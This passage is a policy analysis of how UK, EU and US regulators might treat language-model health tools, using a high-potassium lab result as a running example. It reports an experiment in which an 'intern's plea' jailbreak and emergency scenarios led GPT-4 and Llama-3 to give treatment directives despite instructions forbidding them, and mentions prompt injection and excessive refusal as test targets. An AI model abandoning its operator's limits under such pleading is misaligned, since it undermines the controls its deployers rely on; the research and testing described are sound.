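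| Approach | Version A: rewrites the report | Version C: advises on emergency care |
|---|---|---|
| British device law | Probably not a device if it only restates the result; a device if it interprets the result for a medical purpose | A device; an Approved Body must review it if it gives an indicative diagnosis, otherwise the maker may be able to self-declare |
| NHS purchasing | A clinical safety case if an NHS body buys it, even if it is not a device | A clinical safety case as well as any device certification |
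| NICE framework | Tier B if it counts as communication; tier C if it informs a clinical decision | Tier C, with studies of how well it works |
| South Korean law | Probably outside the approval system unless it gives decision support | Probably a digital medical device that needs the ministry's approval |

Version A has a weaker case than the ambient scribes for falling outside British device law. In the MHRA's examples of scribes that are not devices, a clinician reviews the output, but version A's output goes to the patient. The MHRA also tells makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product, given its design and presentation. Someone who pastes in a report with a potassium of 6.1 marked "high" probably expects to learn whether it is dangerous.

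Countries differ more in how they treat version C. In the EU, a notified body would have to assess it, and in South Korea it would probably need the ministry's approval. In Great Britain, a maker that avoids naming a condition might conclude that version C belongs in class I and needs no outside review before sale.

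## The case for judging a tool by what it does

Even if a maker keeps the name of a condition off version C's screen, the model can still output it when a patient asks. Critics of the intended-use rule therefore think the evidence a regulator asks for should depend on what the software does in use, not on how the company describes it.

Suppose the maker of version A has tested it thoroughly for its stated purpose and found that patients understand its rewrites, which keep the number and the laboratory's warning. A patient with a potassium of 6.1 then types, "Should I skip my tablet tonight?" Nothing in the product prevents a reply, so the patient gets an answer. The maker tested only rewriting, so it has no evidence that the answer is safe, and bad advice here could do as much harm as a wrong dose from version D.

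The stated purpose covers only a small part of what a language model may do. Critics argue that a company that wants the lighter requirements for a narrow purpose should have to show that its product stays within that purpose.

### Gilbert, Freyer and the apps already on sale

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science at TU Dresden, and his colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Nature Medicine*. According to DiMe Society's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), they held that a language model becomes a medical device once it is used in medical decision-making. TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots* gives their reasons: chatbots often produce convincing but false statements, and nobody can be sure of the quality or consistency of their clinical information. They concluded that almost every medical use of a language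 model requires regulatory control in the EU and the US. They also argued that a model that cannot explain its output cannot qualify as non-device decision support in the US.

Two years later, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, listed 16 health products built on language models that were on the market or close to it. They found none approved as a medical device in the EU or US. One product interpreted blood results and gave clinical guidance to lay people. Another, a blood-pressure app with an estimated five million downloads, offered an "AI Doctor" that ran on GPT-4 and suggested diagnoses and treatment plans.

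Freyer and colleagues consider the blood-pressure app a medical device already, because its maker claims a medical purpose. The existing rule therefore covers their worst example, but regulators and app stores failed to apply it. *A future role for health applications of large language models* (2024) also calls for regulators to enforce current law while they develop new frameworks. Freyer and colleagues endorse Gilbert's proposal that each product should have a clear intended purpose and guardrails, meaning technical limits that keep its output within that purpose. Intended use would remain the test, but the product would have to stay within it in practice.

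### Why EU risk management needs a clear purpose

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt make a more fundamental objection in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025). They think language models make it hard to define reliably a device's intended use and the misuse its maker can reasonably foresee. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker starts with that definition, then estimates the risks, adds controls and monitors the device after sale. Each of these later steps depends on the definition.

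Their example is an imaginary tool that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. A doctor uploads a chest X-ray and the patient's notes, then asks a question. One doctor asks about cancer, but another asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess. The tool answers both, so doctors are now using it for lung disease in general, although the maker assessed it only for cancer.

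The maker also has trouble estimating the risk of hallucinations, fabricated statements in a model's output, because their frequency depends on what doctors ask. For example, the tool might invent symptoms that are not in the patient's notes and wrongly diagnose empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. The whole tool looks unacceptable if the maker assumes the worst possible harm, but a low rating would mean accepting a danger that the maker has not measured. Further training helps only partly. Reviewers can teach a model to avoid false statements about pneumonia, but it can still attribute real symptoms of pneumonia to a patient who has none of them.

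After a tool is sold, its maker must decide whether an unexpected answer is a malfunction, a misuse or a new use. Onitiu and colleagues add that the model may learn new conditions from the data it processes. This is less convincing, because most products run a fixed model between updates, and new uses arise when users ask new questions.

They propose that makers work backwards. A maker would first explore what the model can do within a task such as answering medical questions, and then identify the users, uses and hazards that follow. It would settle the intended use only after that, including the kinds of question the tool is for and the remaining risks acceptable for each. The maker of version A, for example, would find out how it handles questions about tablets before writing the label.

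The proposal supplements the existing process and keeps intended use central. It applies only to models that a company has developed or adapted for medicine, so it does not cover general chatbots. A company that licenses its model from another company may need technical details that the supplier will not share.

### The experiment by Weissman and colleagues

A company could try to keep a model within its purpose by telling it what not to do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), tested whether this works, using May and October 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3.

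Each conversation began with an instruction that cast the model as a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation, used in a doctor's office. To keep that status, the model could give only information that supported a health care professional and must not replace or direct that professional's judgement. According to the instruction, a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break these rules, especially in a severe and urgent illness.

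The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care for an imaginary patient. Next they described an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally they tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to get round the rules, by pleading that they were just an intern and did not know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times per model. They also repeated the procedure with a longer instruction containing 48 examples of device and non-device software from the FDA's guidance.

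The table gives the share of replies that met the FDA's description of a device.

| Request | Instruction | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Either | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | Rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | Rules and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | Rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea | Rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The zero for Llama-3 covers only the final text. With the rules alone, the model first gave device-like advice in one of five family medicine replies and three of five psychiatry replies about preventive care, then quickly replaced the text with an apology. A separate check presumably caught these answers after the model wrote them.

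The instruction worked for routine questions but failed in emergencies, where wrong advice is most dangerous. GPT-4 had broken the rules in every emergency before the intern's plea, so the jailbreak was hardly needed. Adding the FDA's examples did not lower the overall rate of rule-breaking in emergencies for either model.

The experiment was small, however. Each percentage for the emergencies and the plea is based on about 25 replies per model, so Llama-3's 52% represents 13 replies. The researchers tested only two ways of writing the instruction, and a commercial product would normally have other controls. They also counted standard first-aid advice as device-like, including GPT-4's advice to call an ambulance, start CPR, and give naloxone for an opioid overdose. Withholding such advice to protect a model's regulatory status would have made the model more dangerous.

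Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems generous, because their examples include Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for anaphylaxis, opioid overdose and acute stroke. Aspirin is not a treatment for the first two, and doctors need to rule out bleeding in the brain before giving it for a stroke. Whatever the quality of the advice, a company could have truthfully told a regulator that it had instructed its model not to direct treatment, and the model would have directed treatment anyway.

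The FDA's new discretion for single recommendations would not change these results much, because all five emergencies were time-critical.

### What newer models do when asked

Both models are now old. In the closest later test, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited 41 models from eight developers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 19 short cases, most about mental health conditions, with three versions of each, told by a clinician, a caregiver and the patient. They asked each model what it would recommend, either in general or for one type of treatment, such as medicines. They ran each combination three times, which gave 35,055 replies.

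The models named about 14 treatments or other resources per reply. They recommended 85% of these and advised against 9%. All 41 models mentioned lisdexamfetamine, the only medicine the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked about medicines, they recommended it to clinicians in 91% of replies and to patients in 79%.

The models adjusted their answers to the person asking. When the question was open, they recommended lisdexamfetamine to clinicians in 92% of replies but to patients in only 18%. They also gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions for clinicians, compared with 4 of 265 for patients and caregivers. The models cannot check who wrote a message, so this caution depends on how the message reads. The clinician's version used the clipped style of a medical chart, so a patient who pasted a line from a hospital letter might get the clinician's answer.

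Flathers and colleagues found that newer models still recommend specific treatments to patients who ask. Their audit does not repeat the 2025 experiment, because they did not instruct the models to avoid recommendations. It is still unknown whether newer models follow such an instruction more reliably in an emergency, so a company should not rely on the old failure rates or assume that the problem has gone away.

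### The AI Airlock workshop

The MHRA examined the same problem on 5 February 2026, at a workshop in its AI Airlock programme. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants included patient representatives and people from the MHRA, NICE, the NHS, industry, clinical practice and academia. They discussed products from two companies but did not test the software, and the published findings are not MHRA policy.

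One product was very close to version A. Numan, a digital health provider, treats its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool. It planned to add personalised explanations of blood tests and wanted to know whether this would make Nu a medical device. Participants thought the use of a patient's own data was a key factor. Nu would approach the boundary once it interpreted someone's results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed that it did.

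The other product was an ambient scribe from TORTUS, which had declared it a class I device. Participants tried to find the point at which writing up a consultation becomes decision support. They noted that errors could do more harm as the scribe became more closely connected to patients' records.

Wording mattered a lot to participants, who felt that "You have this disease" amounts to medical advice, whereas "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user. A company could exploit this distinction by adding "may", and a frightened patient might act the same way after reading either sentence.

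Participants were on firmer ground with the controls they suggested:

- limiting replies to a set list of uses;
- switching off diagnostic output in tools that are not meant for clinical use;
- telling users to seek professional advice when they enter something high-risk;
- watching performance data and customer reviews for signs that people use the tool for other purposes.

They also proposed that makers of products near the boundary publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why the product is not a device and how they keep it from becoming one.

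Two of these controls conflict when applied to version A. To warn a patient about a high-risk input, the tool has to recognise that a potassium of 6.1 is dangerous, which is the kind of interpretation its maker wants to avoid. A rule based on behaviour should therefore not treat every departure from the stated purpose as equally bad, because sending a patient to hospital is much safer than reassuring them.

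Participants also noted that strict limits may make a regulated tool less attractive, and its users may turn to a general chatbot without those limits. They therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would protect the market for regulated tools, but it would also take away explanations that many people now get for free.

### A summary that adds a diagnosis

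In November 2024 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about devices that use generative AI. The FDA's briefing paper, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), describes a product meant to summarise a conversation between a patient and a clinician. If the model hallucinates, the summary may contain a diagnosis that nobody raised. The FDA pointed out that this makes it hard to establish the limits of the product's intended use.

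The FDA's second example is an app that tells patients whether a herb and a drug are known to interact. The agency generally leaves such apps alone if they only look up published reports. A generative version might also recommend another combination of herb and drug, which would be treatment advice.

Both products have gone beyond their stated purpose, but they need different evidence. The summariser's invented diagnosis is an error, so its maker should show that such errors are rare. A trial of how accurate the accidental diagnoses are would make little sense. The herb app will probably make its suggestion whenever patients ask what to take instead, which is a natural question. If the maker leaves that behaviour in place, it has in effect built a treatment tool and should have evidence that the advice is safe.

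The FDA also suggested that the technology itself could affect a product's route to market. A generative device with the same intended use as an older predicate may raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, in which case it could not use the 510(k) route. The agency added that monitoring after sale may be particularly important because testing every conceivable input would be unreasonable.

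The committee advised asking makers for more detail about how their products behave, and the FDA summarised this advice a year later. A submission should describe the product's guardrails and known ways of failing, estimate how often it hallucinates and how serious its errors are, and report the results of stress tests. But the committee still wanted the depth of this evidence to match the product's risk.

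### When the conversation is the treatment

The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health. A chatbot can explain a potassium result without treating the patient, but talking is itself a treatment for depression. *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* describes products ranging from certified therapy chatbots to general ones such as ChatGPT, which people use to discuss their mental health even though the makers do not intend them for clinical use. Both kinds of product may produce nearly the same conversation.

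For the meeting, the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) described a hypothetical product and then changed it step by step. At first, a doctor prescribes a therapy chatbot to an adult with major depression who has refused to see a therapist. The maker then wants to sell it without a prescription. Next, it wants the chatbot to diagnose and treat depression without a clinician, and later to cover several conditions related to sadness. The FDA also asked how the committee's answers would change if the users were children.

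When a maker changes a product's indications, the intended-use rule can account for the change. The rule is harder to apply when a general chatbot drifts into therapy without anyone announcing it. The FDA does not enforce device rules for an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a coping "skill of the day". If a chatbot suggests a skill, asks the next day how it went and then adapts its suggestion, the exchange starts to resemble a course of treatment, but no single message marks the change. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that regulators should treat language models with therapy-like functions as medical devices.

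A treatment claim needs strong evidence. People in mental health studies often improve on a placebo, so trials typically compare the device with a sham version that lacks only the therapeutic part, according to the FDA. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health.

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot is Dartmouth College's study of Therabot, published in 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. This is real evidence for a treatment claim, and far more than most mental health apps have. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of attention and hope. A sham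 chatbot that made friendly conversation would have been a better comparison.

The result also applies only to Therabot, and does not show that a general chatbot helps people with depression, even if its replies look similar. Under a strict capability rule, the maker of that chatbot would have to run its own trial of a treatment it never offered.

### Disclaimers in consumer chatbots

Makers of general chatbots usually deal with this problem by disclaiming medical use. *Do No Harm?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its policies, says its models are not specifically designed or approved to offer medical guidance and bars customers from using them to give personalised health advice without appropriate qualifications or disclaimers. Weissman and colleagues attribute the lack of FDA regulation to such notices, which support the maker's position that it does not intend a medical use.

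The notices have become rare in the answers themselves. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, based on what people search for online, to successive models. They counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell each year, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

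Across all years, only 5.2% of answers about test results and 2.5% of answers about the safety of medicines carried a disclaimer. A patient who asks about potassium and an ACE inhibitor is asking about both topics. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. They also reached the models through developers' interfaces, so their figures would not include a permanent notice on a chatbot's website.

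The 2026 audit by Flathers and colleagues found disclaimers in 11% of replies overall. Most of the cases concerned mental health, which had also attracted more disclaimers in the earlier study, so this figure does not necessarily mean that disclaimers are coming back. Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91% of its replies, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%. Replies to patients and caregivers advised consulting a professional in 95% of cases. That advice is more useful than a disclaimer, but it does little for someone with a potassium level of 6.1 unless it also tells them how soon to seek care.

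The blood-pressure app shows how little a disclaimer can achieve. It opens with a notice that it does not replace professional medical advice. Users can then choose between five AI doctors, each presented as an expert in a medical field. In one test, the reviewers described chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, which can mean a blood clot in the lung, and the app suggested jet lag. In another, a user wrote in despair about an inherited cancer risk. This time the chatbot said that it could not give medical advice, but it did not address the user's distress.

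Participants in the Airlock workshop considered simple disclaimers insufficient, and the FDA's 2026 discussion paper says that a disclaimer does not make advice less directive. A disclaimer is still reasonable evidence of what a company intends if the product's behaviour matches it, but if the product goes on to give a diagnosis, that behaviour is better evidence than the disclaimer.

### The reply: general software and off-purpose use

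Defenders of the intended-use rule answer that a capability test has no natural limit. A spreadsheet can calculate an insulin dose, and a search engine can lead someone to a diagnosis. Nobody regulates these as medical devices, and the MHRA applies the same reasoning to a general language model whose developer makes no medical claims. Under a capability test, a general model would be a device for every disease it can discuss, and its developer would need evidence for all of them. No company could produce that much evidence, so most would probably block health questions.

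The defenders can add that people have long used medical products for purposes the maker did not intend. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs and use devices off-label, meaning outside their approved purposes. Regulators already have ways of dealing with this. EU law requires makers to plan for foreseeable misuse and to investigate off-label use once a product is on the market, and US regulators can look beyond the label for evidence of intended use.

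A language model is also not necessarily too broad to certify. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that in 2025 Prof Valmed became the first language-model product to obtain a CE mark as a class IIb device. This decision-support tool uses a ChatGPT model to search a curated database of guidelines and published literature. Its maker had narrowed the product enough to take it through the existing system.

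General assistants are also becoming easier to classify under the present rule, because some companies now build products specifically for health. Health Law Blog Sweden (2026) described one in January, ChatGPT Health, which lets users link their medical records and data from wellness apps, though it appeared to be unavailable in the EU at the time. A company that asks for medical records will find it harder to argue that its product has no particular connection with medicine.

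This reply defeats the broadest version of the capability argument. A regulator cannot sensibly demand proof for everything a model might do, and the worst products in Freyer and colleagues' list already fall under device law. But the comparison with off-label use is imperfect, because a doctor who prescribes off-label is trained and accountable, whereas a patient asking version A about tonight's tablet is usually neither. A software company also has far more control over how its product is used than a scalpel maker does, because it can decide which questions the product answers.

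It is therefore fair to hold the maker of a medical product responsible for how it answers questions users are likely to ask. Testers could ask version A, in many wordings, whether 6.1 is dangerous and whether to skip a tablet, and count how often it gives personal treatment advice. The maker could then fix the product or produce the evidence required for such advice.

A tool with more users would need more tests. If 3,000 questions about tablets produced no treatment advice, the testers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%, provided the questions resembled those of real patients. But if version A handled 10 million messages a year and 1% of them asked about tablets, a rate of 0.1% would still mean that 100 patients a year received treatment advice that nobody had tested.

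## The case for testing tools as clinicians are tested, and the FDA's 2026 proposal

Three thousand questions about tablets would test one behaviour of version A, but patients can ask it about anything, in any words and in any order, so nobody can write out every question beforehand. Examiners have the same problem with doctors, who will meet cases that no exam anticipated. They test a sample of what a doctor should know, require a period of supervised practice and check again later. Some researchers think regulators should treat open-ended medical AI in the same way, so that the maker of version C would have to show that it can do the job before selling it.

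### Proposals to license clinical AI

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, discussed a bill in the US Congress that would let AI systems prescribe medicines without human approval. They thought independent practice might still be too big a step. But language models were already supporting diagnosis and treatment in general, whereas most of the AI tools the FDA had cleared did narrow, well-defined tasks. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they would license AI much as the US licenses physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One problem they hoped to solve is that a product may combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins, with nobody clearly accountable for the whole.

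Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a related proposal in *JAMA*. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) concerns agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case, and it attributes demand for them to the shortage of doctors. Version D fits the definition, and version C probably does too. The proposal would not obviously change the rules for communication tools, because version A only explains and a clinician reviews version B's drafts.

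Patel and Blumenthal's article in *JAMA Health Forum* covers generative AI in clinical practice more broadly. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that the two consider current device frameworks "ill equipped" to evaluate such tools. They want continuous learning, regular assessment and supervised practice instead. Patel works on regulatory strategy at Google, which sells foundation models and has a stake in what replaces the device rules.

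According to Innolitics, the FDA also cites a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article by Freyer and colleagues in support of evaluating AI the way medicine evaluates clinicians. The idea fits well with Freyer and colleagues' call for each product to have a clear purpose and guardrails, because a stated purpose can define what the test should cover.

In some ways a language model is easier to examine than a doctor. Testers can ask it the same question in a thousand different wordings overnight, without involving a patient, and repeat the test after every update. We can infer more from a doctor's examination result, though, because human abilities tend to go together. A graduate who can explain how the kidneys handle potassium will almost never leave the warning out of a two-line laboratory report, whereas a language model might do both. The model may also have been trained on the examination questions,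 and any fault in it reaches all its users at once, not just one doctor's patients. These are reasons to examine the products more widely and more often than doctors.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA discussed the idea in its 18 August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, which includes 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that the paper does not set expectations for the evidence in future submissions or address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes.

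Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. For earlier AI devices, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Until then, policy developed through decisions on individual products. For generative AI, there are few such decisions. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing a product cleared in December 2025 in which a language model handles the conversation and decisions follow a fixed protocol.

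Makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. The FDA's main argument is that a generative device may have too many of both for this to work, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency is therefore considering what it calls a competency-based approach. The maker would first test the product on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that involve no patient care, and then confirm its performance under clinical conditions. The amount of testing would depend on the product's risk.

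The FDA would examine the finished product as users receive it, not the foundation model alone. Versions A to D would therefore face four different examinations even though they share a model. The agency took the idea of an examination from the licensing proposals, but a product would still need clearance or approval as a device instead of a licence.

### The activity axis and the consequence axis

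The FDA would grade each function of a product on two axes. The first is the activity the function performs and how independently it does so. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions:

- non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event;
- action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
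- action under the supervision of a health care professional;
- fully autonomous action.

Actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a medicine and starting a set of clinical orders.

The second axis is the harm that could follow if somebody relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, as reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or on how to adjust basal (long-acting) insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

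The FDA's grid resembles the IMDRF's from 2014, with two useful changes. It separates software that advises from software that acts, and software that acts under supervision from software that acts alone, whereas the IMDRF puts software that gives decisive information in the same column as software that delivers treatment. The FDA also grades the consequences of an error instead of the patient's condition. For example, a chatbot that tells stroke patients where to park serves people in critical condition, but a wrong answer would do little harm.

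The FDA may also place measurement and laboratory-test functions higher on the consequence axis, even when they don't direct anyone to act, because users often cannot check the output. A patient who sees a potassium of 6.1 cannot tell whether the true figure is 4.1. The four potassium products use the laboratory's figure without checking it, so this concern applies first to the machine that produced it. But a patient often cannot check version A's explanation either.

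### How the FDA would judge advice in a conversation

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and would judge it by an output's substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, more personal or more focused on action, even if it never uses "recommend", "should" or "consider". These sentences about the same result become steadily more directive:

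- "High potassium can affect the heartbeat."
- "A level of 6.1 can affect the heartbeat in people who take your medicine."
- "People with your result and your medicine usually have an urgent heart tracing."
- "Go to the emergency department now."

The third sentence contains no instruction, but most readers would take it as one. Participants in the UK's AI Airlock workshop thought that "may" made a sentence less like medical advice. Under the FDA's approach, makers gain less by softening their wording, but the approach is harder to apply because reviewers could disagree about where information becomes direction.

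Tools for patients may rank higher on the consequence axis because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer, an assumption that the Chamber of Commerce disputes. The FDA raises a similar question about generalist clinicians who use a tool in a specialist's field. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency sees a link between this issue and the fourth criterion for decision support, which concerns independent review. The concern is reasonable, but it fits poorly on the consequence axis. An untreated potassium of 6.1 is equally dangerous whether a patient or a cardiologist reads the explanation. The reader's expertise affects the chance of acting on a mistake, which the grid's two axes do not measure separately.

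A conversation can also move along the activity axis, from what potassium does to whether to take tonight's tablet. A maker who tested only users' first questions would miss this shift. The FDA is considering assessing conversational products over realistic exchanges like this one.

For tools that tell people when to seek care, the FDA would count errors in both directions. If a tool under-escalates, patients get help too late. If it over-escalates, patients get unnecessary care and anxiety, hospitals get extra work, and people may stop believing the warnings. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 patients with high potassium use version C and 500 of them need emergency treatment. One design sends everybody to hospital, so it misses no emergencies but makes 9,500 unnecessary referrals. Another sends 490 of the 500 patients who need emergency treatment and 950 of those who don't. The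 first design catches 10 more emergencies but makes 8,550 more unnecessary referrals, or 855 for each extra emergency caught. Many people would accept 855 extra visits to save a life, but a crowded emergency department would also take longer to treat its other patients. A maker has to decide how many unnecessary referrals to accept for each extra emergency caught before it can set a pass mark.

### The ten benchmark elements

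The FDA has proposed ten elements for the benchmarks. A maker would use those that suit its product's purpose and risk. The table shows the agency's main concerns, as Innolitics lists them. The test beside each concern is invented and based on the potassium result.

| Element | What the FDA would examine | A possible potassium test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | How soon the device escalates a developing case; whether it reassures too much | The patient mentions palpitations in the fourth message |
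| Scope and boundaries | Whether the device stays within its task under pressure, without refusing too much | The patient begs for a decision about tonight's tablet |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | The sample may have burst blood cells |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, interactions and special populations | The patient also takes a potassium supplement |
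| Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions; settling on an answer too early | The report does not mention kidney function |
| Quantitative and measurement analysis | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values | The report gives a potassium of 61 |
| Communication and comprehension | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language and automation bias | The patient reads at a primary-school level |
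| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs and long conversations | Fifty wordings of the same question |
| Performance across subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels | The question comes in a regional dialect |
| Agentic competencies | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, and human checks before irreversible steps | The prescribing system returns an error halfway through a dose change |

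The communication element is the most relevant to the dispute over lighter rules. Device law has generally treated communication as a reason to regulate a product less, but here a device can fail on communication as well as on clinical knowledge. Even an accurate explanation would fail if readers with limited health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) misunderstood it.

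The parts of this element can also conflict. Empathy may call for a calming tone, but a tool loses marks under the first safety element for too much reassurance. "Try not to worry, your doctor will go through this with you" is kind but, for this result, dangerous. Clear, confident writing may also add to automation bias by making readers less likely to question what they read, so a tool could improve its readability score while making its remaining errors more harmful.

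A clinician can grade an explanation's reading level, tone and accuracy, but already knows what a high potassium result means and so cannot easily tell whether the text would teach it to someone else. For version A, the maker should therefore add human factors testing with lay readers.

The scope element gives makers a way to measure the capability critics' main complaint. Testers would try adversarial prompts and emotional manipulation, like the intern's plea in the experiment by Weissman and colleagues. They would also try long conversations that drift off the subject and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take over the behaviour of the model reading it. Excessive refusal also counts as a failure, so a maker could not pass by having the tool decline every question that mentions medication.

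Suppose a patient asks version A whether to skip tonight's dose. A good answer would leave that decision to a clinician but explain that the result needs attention today and give the number to call. That answer respects the limit on treatment advice, but it also directs the patient to act, so the maker may have moved version A one position along the activity axis by making it safer. If evidence requirements rise steeply at that point, the maker has a reason to prefer a vaguer and worse answer.

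The FDA's suggested methods would make it harder for a company to score its own product too leniently. The company would set the methods and pass marks before testing, base the marking on guidelines or expert-validated criteria, and use markers independent of both the company and the model's developer. Another language model could do some of the marking if it were equally independent. Public benchmarks cost little to use, but models may have trained on them, the best models may already score near the maximum, and the questions may not resemble real use. The FDA asks whether outside organisations could maintain test sets and run parts of the assessment. A shared examination would let reviewers compare products if the questions stayed secret.

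### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in practice, so the FDA would add one or more of five forms of clinical confirmation. They are listed here in rising order of rigour and patient exposure, with version C as the example:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker uses past patients' records and may add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
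2. In a shadow deployment, the tool runs in a working clinic and the maker records its advice, but nobody uses that advice in care.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients, as they do in medical schools.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases. They may or may not know that the output came from software.
5. The most rigorous form is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

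The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. That is sensible for many tools, but the cheaper methods are limited when a tool holds a conversation. In a test based on old records, if version C asks whether the patient feels weak and the record does not include the answer, the test cannot continue. Actors can answer follow-up questions, so they provide a better test of the tool's questioning. But an actor who has learned the case already knows that the result is dangerous, and cannot show whether a frightened patient would understand the advice and follow it.

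The maker also needs something to compare the tool with, and for open-ended answers the FDA suggests either the consensus of a qualified panel or a median clinician in practice. Suppose the median clinician misjudges 8 of every 100 urgent potassium cases and version C misjudges 6. Version C is then better than the median clinician but worse than the panel, whose answer is correct by definition. Digital Health Insights points out that human clinicians have no strict limit on how many errors they may make. The median clinician is the fairer comparison if patients would otherwise see one, but for version A the alternative is often no explanation.

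Sample size is another problem. The FDA concedes that these designs might lack the statistical power of a traditional effectiveness study. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% error rate from an 8% one at the usual significance level, the maker would need about 2,500 urgent cases each for the tool and the clinicians. Fewer would be enough if both judged the same cases. Either way, a single hospital might take years to collect enough cases in a shadow deployment.

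### The four potassium products on the FDA's grid

The FDA has not classified products like these, so the positions below are a reading of its examples.

| Version | Position on the activity axis | Consequence of an error at 6.1 | Evidence that would be most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewrites the report | Non-directive if it gives the result and background; action-directing if it conveys urgency | Severe, and the patient may not notice | Communication, scope and escalation tests with lay readers |
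| B: drafts a reply | Information for the clinician; action-directing if it proposes a next step | Severe if the clinician misses it | Tests against the patient's record, then clinician adjudication |
| C: advises on emergency care | Action-directing | Severe in one direction, wasteful in the other | Escalation tests, actors, and probably a prospective study |
| D: changes the dose | Supervised action if a clinician approves each change; otherwise fully autonomous | Severe | Dosing and agentic tests, then a prospective study |

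For a potassium of 6.1, all four products are near the top of the consequence axis and differ only in their activity. Version A would be much lower if it explained only results showing mildly raised cholesterol. A version that explains every kind of laboratory report covers both cases, so its place depends on whether a reviewer considers the typical result or the worst one.

Some current US policy seems inconsistent with the grid. Under the 2022 policy, the FDA generally does not enforce its requirements for software that uses a symptom questionnaire to recommend the right type of health care facility. On the grid, a language model that does this for chest pain would count as directing action with severe consequences. The discussion paper leaves the 2022 policy in force, so for now a product could rank high on the grid and still need no submission.

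### What the FDA has not settled

The grid applies only to functions that are already medical devices, and the FDA has not said which generative functions those are. For communication tools, this matters more than the content of the examination. If version A stays outside device law, its maker doesn't have to put it through the test, even if the communication element would suit it well. Hall Render says some uses of AI agents, such as patient outreach, care coordination and clinical documentation, may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

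Crowell & Moring advises companies to reconsider whether their patient-facing tools are exempt, even those they describe as educational. That is prudent, but the FDA has not changed the exemptions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that until the agency explains what it wants, most companies are working on uses that do not trigger device rules, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

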